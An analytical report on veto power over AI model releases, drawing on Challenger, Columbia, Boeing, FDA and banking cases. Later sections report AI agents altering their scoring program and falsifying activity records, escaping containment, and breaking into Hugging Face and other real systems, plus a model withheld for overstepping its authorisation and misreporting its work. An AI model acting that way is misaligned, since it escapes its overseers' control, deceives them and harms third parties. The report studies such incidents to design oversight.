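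The effect of extra veto players depends on what happens if they cannot agree. Disagreement keeps an unreleased model off the market but leaves a running one in service. Suppose two reviewers must both agree before the company withdraws a model, and each independently recognises 80 per cent of unsafe models. They will withdraw only 64 per cent of the unsafe models, leaving 36 per cent in use. If both had been required to approve the release instead, only 4 per cent of unsafe models would have got through.

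The 36 per cent figure is the same as when either reviewer could approve a release alone. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two rules are equivalent, because if it takes two objections to stop a project, one approval is enough to start it. A cautious company should therefore require several people to agree to a release but let any one of them suspend a model afterwards. This matters most for internal deployment, where engineers may use a model for months before anyone asks whether they should.

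### When one person can act or block alone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone. Even if all of them want only the common good, they will take the action more often than they should, because the person who most overestimates its benefits decides for the whole group. Armstrong's reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less.

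Suppose five people each hold a copy of an unsafe model's weights, and each will publish them if she thinks the model is safe. If each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will publish the weights. Competing companies with similar models are in much the same position.

The opposite problem occurs when any one of five people can block a release. If each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of safe models, together they block 41 per cent, and the most pessimistic reviewer decides for everyone. But publishing weights is permanent, whereas a company can ask the reviewers to reconsider a blocked model. Letting one person block a release is therefore less dangerous than letting one person publish, as long as someone has to reconsider the refusal.

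Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should take the group's judgement into account as well as their own. This is good advice for someone about to publish weights that four equally careful people have decided to keep private. It is riskier for a reviewer with a veto, because she would approve models on the strength of her colleagues' approval, the same habit that made the unanimous panel unreliable.

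The history of unilateral action also gives the principle only uncertain support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends acting alone, stresses that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. Their argument is strongest for irreversible actions, such as publishing weights, and weaker for a limited release that the company can end.

### What can a board refuse if it knows only what staff tell it?

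A second approval from the board of directors may add little if the directors have no information of their own. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a superior and a subordinate who each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. If the superior succeeds, she chooses the project herself. If she fails but the subordinate succeeds, she does best to accept his proposal, as long as their interests are similar enough.

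The subordinate therefore has the real authority whenever he is informed and his superior is not. Suppose a board investigates one model in ten for itself, while staff understand nine in ten. If which models the board investigates is independent of which ones staff understand, staff effectively decide on 81 per cent of the models, although the board could lawfully refuse any of them.

On the numbers from the earlier examples, an uninformed board would mostly ratify the reviewer's decision. After one reviewer has approved a model, the odds that it is safe are 85.5 to 1, so directors who know nothing else should refuse it only if a wrongful release would be more than 85.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the board's own investigators have also tested the model and found a problem, that threshold falls to 10.7. A board that approves nearly everything may therefore be acting sensibly on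 very little information, and giving it investigators would change its decisions more than giving it a stronger right to refuse.

Aghion and Tirole find that real authority shifts to subordinates when their superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is vulnerable to both problems, because its four part-time members apparently have no staff and must judge models on a launch schedule. The committee probably gets more real authority from its habit of asking for more data before a final review than from its right to approve releases.

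Subordinates show less initiative when tighter control leaves them with less real authority. If a board often overruled its safety staff, the staff might put less effort into investigating models. This risk seems smaller when the board investigates a few models in depth and trusts the staff on the rest.

### Delay, resubmission and dismissal

Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that the basic theory leaves out time. In their 1988 paper, they add that delay can make a project less valuable, partly because competitors act in the meantime. They find that a hierarchy is slowest because each level waits for the one below, and a committee is fastest because its members work at the same time.

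Suppose each of five reviewers needs two weeks to review a model. If they work one after another and stop at the first refusal, an unsafe model spends an average of 2.5 weeks in review and a safe one spends 8.2 weeks, so most of the delay is to safe models. A committee working at the same time would finish in two weeks, but all five members would have to review every model.

The theory also assumes that nobody reviews the same project twice, but a company can resubmit a refused model. If the company changes nothing and the reviewer judges afresh each time, an unsafe model has a 49 per cent chance of approval within three attempts. A company that fixes the fault before resubmitting is using the review as intended. The rules should therefore require a change to the model or new evidence before a second attempt.

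The most serious omission for an AI company is that the people who want the release can often overrule or dismiss the reviewers. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the premise that a boss cannot delegate formal authority within a firm. She can promise to ratify a subordinate's decisions, but she will keep that promise only while her reputation for keeping it is worth more to her than the decision at hand. She is therefore most likely to break it over a launch that could decide the company's future.

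Fear of dismissal can undo the benefit of a second approval. Suppose two reviewers have the same skill as before, but each is so afraid of losing her job that she approves half of the models she would otherwise refuse. Each then approves 95 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of unsafe ones. If both must approve a release, 90 per cent of safe models and 36 per cent of unsafe ones get through. A single reviewer who could refuse without fear would approve the same share of safe models but only 20 per cent of unsafe ones.

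## What do other industries show about vetoes that hold and vetoes that fail?

Investigators in spaceflight, banking, aviation and medicine have examined real decisions and what happened when people objected, whereas formal models must rely on assumptions about how often reviewers give in to pressure. Much of the investigators' evidence comes from disasters, because governments don't set up commissions to study launches that engineers rightly stopped. The evidence is therefore more useful for explaining how vetoes fail than for measuring how often they work.

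### How did an objection to the Challenger launch become an approval?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that, on the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching.

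Their reason was the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). On the 53°F flight, a year earlier, soot had got past an O-ring. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told NASA's managers on a conference call that the shuttle should not fly below 53°F.

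At first the objection worked as a veto. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately. They asked for five minutes and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said this had to be a management decision and asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision. When Thiokol rejoined the call, Kilminster recommended launching. A NASA manager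 asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The objection failed because the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers who opposed the launch. Before earlier flights, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, Lund testified, he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the booster would not work, and they couldn't. NASA's managers had asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern. He had none, although he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how O-rings behave in the cold. The missing data would normally have been a reason to wait, but with the burden reversed it became a reason to fly. Nobody announced the change, and Lund said he recognised it only several days later.

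Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had a serious argument against the proposed 53°F limit. Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and he thought it might ground the shuttle until April. If the boosters were safe, that would have been a long delay with no safety benefit. But when Thiokol first raised the problem that afternoon, it suggested waiting only until midday or later the next day, when the air would be warmer.

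Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this, and Mason said that NASA's reaction had little effect on his thinking. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. NASA kept asking until Thiokol withdrew its veto, rather than overriding it. This is easier when the veto holder depends on the other side for business.

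### Why did the Columbia board want a separate technical authority?

NASA had a written rule that could have stopped the launch. After O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, it placed a launch constraint on later missions, which barred the shuttle from flying until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy had the power to waive it and did so for six flights in a row. According to the Commission, neither the launch director nor the two most senior shuttle officials knew about the constraint or the waivers.

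The booster project also decided that O-ring damage was not an "anomaly", so it did not file the reports that would have gone to the shuttle programme's manager. The people responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule therefore decided which dangers their superiors heard about.

The Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office within months, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head did not get direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on other programmes for money. In 1990 congressional auditors reported that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA did not centralise the funding. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent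 safety body, NASA and its main contractor each hold one of three "keys" to every launch, so that the safety body could stop any flight.

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and its crew of seven died. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles throughout the programme, and NASA had come to accept these strikes without adequate engineering reasons.

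NASA initially told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the Board found that safety staff had often stayed silent. Engineers who studied the foam strike during Columbia's last flight had the right expertise, but their assignment was vague and they had little direct contact with mission managers. A right to stop work is of little use to staff who can't get their analysis to the people making the decision.

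The Board asked for an independent technical authority. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, explained the principle to the journalist Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to Spaceflight Now, the authority's proposed duties included deciding what counted as an anomaly, independently verifying that each shuttle was ready, and being the only body that could waive a technical standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

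NASA created an independent engineering capacity and resumed shuttle flights in July 2005. BTW Media recounts that an outside task group judged the agency to have met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before flights resumed. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, NASA had turned mandatory requirements into "best-effort" goals when they proved difficult, which could teach staff that nothing was mandatory. On the first flight, the shuttle shed a large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights for another redesign.

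Before the next flight, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" because of the remaining foam risk. Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them. Both accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight ended safely, though that doesn't show whether Griffin was right to take the risk. This time the objections reached the head of the agency and he took responsibility for overruling them, but the two officials could still only advise.

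### Did banks with stronger risk officers take less risk?

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) compares American banks with stronger and weaker risk controls. Accident investigations usually examine one organisation at a time, so they can't show how similar organisations with better controls would have done. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed companies that owned banks and together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They searched company filings from 1994 to 2009 for signs of how much power each bank gave its risk managers.

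They combined six measures into an index:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Only 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. By the time of the crisis, researchers who checked only whether a bank had a risk officer would therefore have found no difference between the banks. Yet even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid people at fewer than half of them.

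Ellul and Yerramilli measured "tail risk" by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days each year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had about 10.6 per cent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with 5 to 13 per cent less tail risk, depending on the method. The average loss on the worst days was 4.7 per cent, so this is a modest reduction of about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

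A bank's caution may explain both why it pays its risk officer well and why it avoids dangerous loans, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. If the weak controls had been an oversight, a large loss should have prompted these banks to fix them.

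Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture, and the association remained. It also remained when they predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size after 1998, which should not depend on the bank's own attitude to risk. They conclude that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell cause from coincidence here.

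The index doesn't record whether a risk officer could refuse a trade, so the study is stronger evidence for giving reviewers status and expert directors to report to than for giving them a veto. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index in two, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight, while higher profits were associated with the risk officer's relative pay. A well-paid risk officer may achieve little if the directors don't understand her warnings or act on them.

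### When Boeing's employees did the regulator's work

An American aircraft maker can't sell a new design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, so the FAA holds an external veto. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the makers' own employees. Boeing engineers confirmed on its behalf that parts of the 737 MAX met the rules. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the case as a warning about independence.

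In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that Boeing had seen signs of danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

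The employees doing this delegated work acted on the regulator's behalf, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee also obtained, 39 per cent of them said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Reviews by the Transportation Department's inspector general in 2020 and 2021 found that Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. FAA staff involved in test flights knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, and the agency fully understood the system only after the first crash. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept formal authority over the aircraft while much of the real authority had passed to Boeing. Nobody asked the FAA officials who could have rejected the more powerful software whether it was acceptable.

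Delegation has advantages. The FAA could not employ enough engineers to inspect every part of every aircraft, and the people who design a system usually know it best. American air travel had become extremely safe while the agency relied on delegation. The problem was that the agency delegated too much and the delegates had too little protection from their employer.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 still lets the FAA delegate its powers to manufacturers' employees, but the agency must approve those employees. Manufacturers must also disclose critical safety information to the FAA, and supervisors may not interfere with the delegates' work. In February 2024 an expert panel created under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish delegates through their pay or their ranking for furloughs.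 A law against interference is hard to enforce when an employer can harm someone's career without dismissing her, for example by giving her a smaller raise.

### What happened to drugs approved just before a deadline?

The FDA employs its own reviewers, so drug companies can't reduce their pay, but time pressure can still influence them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In exchange, the agency agreed to target decision times of six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for others. If the FDA missed a date, the drug still needed approval, so the targets put pressure on reviewers to decide without formally favouring approval.

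Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) that the FDA's approvals had bunched in the weeks before its review deadlines. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds that the company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. The odds that the drug later needed the most serious kind of warning label were 4.4 times as high.

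These estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also disputed the data, saying it contained errors about individual drugs. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data, repeated the analysis and stood by their main conclusion. A 2012 study by Carpenter and three other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the original estimates of its size.

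Another explanation is that the riskiest drugs raise the most questions, so their reviews take all the time available. These drugs might have had more problems no matter when the FDA approved them. The 2012 study suggests that deadlines themselves could do harm by cutting short the discussions late in a review. Reviewers also have the least time to investigate a doubt at that stage.

The deadlines also made reviews faster and got useful drugs to patients sooner. A review without a target date can keep a safe drug from patients for years, because officials seldom face consequences for a refusal that nobody notices. A deadline is dangerous when approving the drug by that date is easier than asking for more evidence.

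### Stopping a trial on evidence the company cannot see

The FDA decides whether to approve a drug after the company has tested it, but the drug can also harm people during the tests. In a large trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is receiving the new drug, and the company doesn't see each group's results until the end. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews those results during the trial and can recommend stopping it if too many patients are dying on the new drug.

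In December 2006 the safety committee monitoring the main trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer expected to be one of its most important products, advised the company to stop the trial. Of about 15,000 patients, 82 taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer ended the trial and gave up the drug at once, although it had spent about $800 million on it and had praised its prospects to investors only days before.

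This review was legally advisory, so Pfizer could have carried on, but in practice it had little choice. Once it knew about the deaths, continuing would have meant giving patients a drug that appeared to be killing them, and doctors, hospital ethics committees and regulators would have had strong reasons to intervene. Pfizer also could not explain away a worrying trend as it developed, because it had not seen the figures.

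Committees like this usually agree in advance how strong the evidence must be before they recommend stopping a trial. This protects patients and makes it less likely that a good drug is abandoned by mistake. A committee that checks the deaths ten times during a trial has ten chances to see an alarming difference that is only luck, so it normally demands stronger evidence early on. Agreeing on the rule beforehand also makes it harder for either side to change the standard when the results arrive, as NASA and Thiokol did in a single evening.

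### Which conditions recur?

Five conditions recur in these cases. For each one, the table gives an example of what went wrong without it and a way to meet it.

| Condition | What happened without it | One way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate budget and career | Safety offices at NASA's centres relied on money from the programmes they checked | NASA has its most critical software checked by a team with its own managers and budget |
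| Own access to the data | FAA certification engineers didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful | A data monitoring committee sees the results before the company does |
| A burden of proof on those who want to proceed | Thiokol's engineers had to show that the booster would fail | A drug company has to show that its drug is safe enough |
| No deadline that pushes reviewers towards yes | Drug approvals bunched just before the FDA's target dates | The review period starts again when important evidence changes |
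| Protection for people who object | Boeing's delegates feared the consequences of reporting pressure | Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it without punishment |

The software team and the Toyota line are among fifty older mechanisms that Rosenbacke and colleagues collected. They observe that almost all started as a single rule that one organisation adopted without waiting for others.

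A veto can hold without meeting all five conditions. Drug companies choose and pay the members of many data monitoring committees, which seems to break the first condition. But the members have careers elsewhere, and the company cannot easily contradict evidence it hasn't seen. Boeing's delegates were in a much weaker position because they depended on the company for their whole livelihood. Access to data is probably the hardest condition to replace, as the FAA's experience with MCAS suggests.

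Even formal access to information fails if an organisation prefers not to know about problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies and officials followed the formal procedures while serious problems persisted.

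A well-protected reviewer may also decline to use her power. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. Its Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years. It used many of its milder measures but never its strongest. Stopping a large organisation does immediate and visible harm, while the disaster it prevents is uncertain, so refusing is hard even for a reviewer whose independence removes some of the pressure to approve.

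These conditions also don't prevent wrongful refusals, and some make them more likely. A reviewer with a secure job and no deadline can wait indefinitely for perfect evidence. If people blame her only for approvals that go wrong, refusing is always safer for her. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar problem among surgeons, who can lower their death rates by refusing the sickest patients. They suggest judging whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, regardless of the outcome.

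### Where does AI differ?

AI companies release models much faster than other industries certify aircraft or drugs. A standard drug review takes about ten months, which is long enough for one frontier model to replace another. The bank risk committees that Ellul and Yerramilli studied met about five times a year on average, so a committee on that schedule could miss most of the process from training to release. A company that waits can also lose its lead over a rival, so reviewers will face Mulloy's objection about delay at almost every release.

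AI tests are also weaker evidence. Aircraft software must follow detailed standards that let an auditor trace each requirement throughout the program's life, as Kierans and colleagues describe. No comparable method can trace why a frontier model behaves as it does. Thiokol's engineers could name the temperature below which they had no experience, while an AI reviewer often can't identify the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. If a company had to prove that a model was safe in every situation, it could never release one. A burden of proof therefore works for AI only if someone decides beforehand which tests a model must pass and how much uncertainty is acceptable.

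Unlike O-rings, which behave the same way whether or not engineers are watching, AI models can also interfere with their own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 altered the program that scored them and falsified records of their activity. Independent access to data must therefore include records that the model can't change. Otherwise, a company could give a reviewer a false account without either knowing it.

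The most important difference is that an AI model, unlike an aircraft design on paper, can do harm before anyone approves its release. Kierans and colleagues argue that the risks of AI arise during development, for example if a model escapes control. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A launch review like the one NASA held before each flight would have come too late to stop these intrusions.

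Data monitoring committees are a closer precedent because they watch for harm while a test is still running. An AI company could agree in advance which events would halt a training run or an evaluation, and give outsiders the records they need to spot those events. But a drug trial takes months to produce a worrying number of deaths, while AI agents can break into another company's systems within hours. Someone on duty would have to have the power to stop them, or there would have to be an automatic shutdown that staff can reverse later. The organisations that the AI agents broke into also hadn't agreed to take part, as patients in a drug trial do.

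## What changes when no outside body holds the veto?

A company can refuse to release its own model even if no outside body can force it to, and AI companies did this several times in 2026. But the company can also change the arrangements that led it to refuse, and it alone bears the losses from waiting.

When no outside body holds the veto, a company can rewrite its own rules. A drug maker that disagrees with the FDA's standard of evidence has to persuade the agency or Congress to change it, while Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times in 2026 without needing a regulator's consent. A company can also replace the people who apply the rules. For example, OpenAI's executives do not have to reappoint a member of the Safety Advisory Group who keeps objecting.

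Decisions inside a company can also stay secret. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally asked for a delay, and the public knows this only because the committee's chair had to testify in a lawsuit. Outsiders who never hear about a committee's refusals can't tell if it stops making them.

The fourth difference is competition. A regulator can apply the same test to every company in its jurisdiction, whereas a company can slow only itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a laboratory that pauses while its competitors continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

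A government's veto has similar weaknesses. Legislators can repeal a law, ministers can replace an official, and a regulator has little power over a laboratory abroad. But a company can't repeal the law or replace the official by itself.

### Why is it so costly to wait alone?

A simple game shows why a company that would like to wait may release anyway. Two companies have similar models, and each could make its model safer by holding it back for a few months. The table gives the value of each outcome in arbitrary units, with company A's result first.

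| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A releases** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If both companies wait, they sell safer products and neither loses market share to the other. If only one releases, it takes most of the market and gets a payoff of 10, while its rival gets 3. If both release, they split the market, but both suffer if an accident damages the industry.

Company A does better by 2 if it releases, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 5 each, although both would have had 8 if they had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

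An expected penalty above 2 for an early release reverses the result, because waiting is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. If a regulator catches and punishes one early release in four, the penalty has to be above 8.

The penalty must apply to both companies. Suppose only A has promised to wait, and breaking the promise would reduce its payoff by 3 through lost trust. A now does better to wait, but B still does better to release, so A gets 3 and B gets 10. Without the promise, A would get 5. A company in this position has a reason to drop its promise once it believes its rival won't wait.

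Companies release models repeatedly, which makes waiting easier to sustain. Each company can wait as long as the other does, and release in every later round if the other stops waiting. A company that releases while the other waits then gets 10 once and 5 in every later round, instead of 8 every round. If it values each round at d times the one before, waiting is worthwhile when 8/(1 − d) ≥ 10 + 5d/(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.4.

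That calculation assumes each company immediately sees what the other has done. Everyone notices a public release, but a company can train a model or use it internally without telling anyone. If the rival finds out only after two rounds, d must be at least 0.63. A company that expects the next model to decide the whole race will give later rounds much less weight than that.

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that early release does harm. If both models are already safe, waiting only keeps useful products from people. Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, a reward of more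 than 2 for waiting would work as well as a penalty of more than 2 for releasing.

### When have companies held a model back?

The clearest case of costly restraint is Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, because the company could have sold the model. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reprints, Amodei wrote that releasing it to everyone would have been much more rational economically. He also wrote that many companies used the time to secure their systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. Both claims come from Amodei himself, who made them months later while defending the company's record.

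OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell slightly short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and making it persist when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models.

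Safety and commercial interest partly coincided here, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that endangered the public but pleased its users. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, since it had disclosed days earlier that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies.

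Anthropic's next act of restraint was to delay pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

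The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At least one rival had kept up its pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals.

The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date, won't see when training starts, and have only Anthropic's word for the delay. Anthropic also decides when the security work is good enough. The post points out that the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, as a risk to investors.

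The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a company that misleads investors in one can face legal action. Outsiders may also see more than the objection implies, since staff from the evaluation organisation METR have worked inside Anthropic since October. But neither securities law nor METR would stop Anthropic from starting the training run early.

The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent during trading on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise can't show how much investors valued the delay. If investors do reward caution, a company loses less by waiting than it does in the game.

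Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The wait restricts internal deployment and gives staff time to study a model before they use it to help build its successor.

Nobody has to approve the model on day 15, however, so the wait is not an approval gate. If a test takes 20 days, the research can begin before the result arrives unless somebody intervenes. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities research and which is exempt as safety research. The two can be hard to separate, since a better method of finding a model's mistakes may also make the next model more useful.

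### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how a company can loosen its own limits without breaking a rule. As Semafor explains, the earlier policy required Anthropic to halt training at a set level of capability if it was not sure the model was safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. A member of Anthropic's board wrote that the company should avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

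One reason was competition. An executive told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved. Company A is in the same position in the game after it has made a promise that B has not.

Another reason was flexibility, which Amodei cited when Calvin criticised the change. Under a fixed threshold, a badly designed test might stop a safe model, and the developer would lose time to less careful rivals for no benefit.

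A company that drops its pledge to pause because rivals are racing ahead is citing something that was always likely to happen. The pledge is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company will most want to drop it. Openly rewriting the policy is better than secretly breaking it, but the public loses the same protection either way.

In the repeated game, companies wait because each has promised to slow down only if its rivals do the same. These promises fail if one company can carry on in secret. Anthropic made such a pledge in June, and Tech Trenches dismisses it as one Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse. That is too pessimistic if companies can check one another.

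In November the same company delayed training for six weeks on its own, with no such pledge in force. It could evidently slow down alone for that long, despite what the two chief executives had suggested. The delay doesn't show whether Anthropic could wait for a year, and outsiders can't tell from either event what the company will do next. Amodei writes in Part 2 of his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out in time.

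### Who could have stopped OpenAI's agents?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing escaped their restrictions, and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Not For Private Gain* and Rosenbacke et al. describe several points at which OpenAI's staff could have stopped the work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
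| May | Engineers noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance | The message board stayed in use until early July |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Staff patched and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board |
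| 7 July | The crash was three days old | Staff resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| Mid-July | Nobody had realised that the agents were attacking Hugging Face | The attack lasted a weekend |
| 21 July | OpenAI had identified its own models as the attackers | OpenAI disclosed the incident |

On 27 June the responders had evidence linking the activity to a particular evaluation. They gave advice, so someone else may have made the final decision, but Not For Private Gain's account doesn't name that person. If the responders thought they had to prove danger before recommending a stop, they were in the same position as Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

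The decision of 7 July is easier to understand, because engineers routinely fix a fault and carry on, and a crashed server is rarely the start of an attack on another company. But the engineers removed the agents' means of communication without finding out why the agents had been using it, and within days the agents had built another.

OpenAI's board might have stopped the evaluations if it had known about them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee played any part in these decisions. Other employees evidently knew of similar problems, since one acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

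Hugging Face had no chance to object before the attack. It discovered the intrusion, disclosed it publicly and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected its own models to the attack only after that disclosure, about a week after the event.

An outside body with a veto over public releases would have had nothing to decide, because OpenAI was still training and testing the models. To help, it would have needed prompt reports of containment failures and the power to keep the evaluations closed until OpenAI had explained the failures. It could then have acted on 27 June or 7 July, though its staff might have agreed with OpenAI's engineers that the problem was minor.

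### What can embedded evaluators do?

After the attack, companies began to give outsiders a closer look at their work. In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators. These are people from an independent organisation who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Their job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

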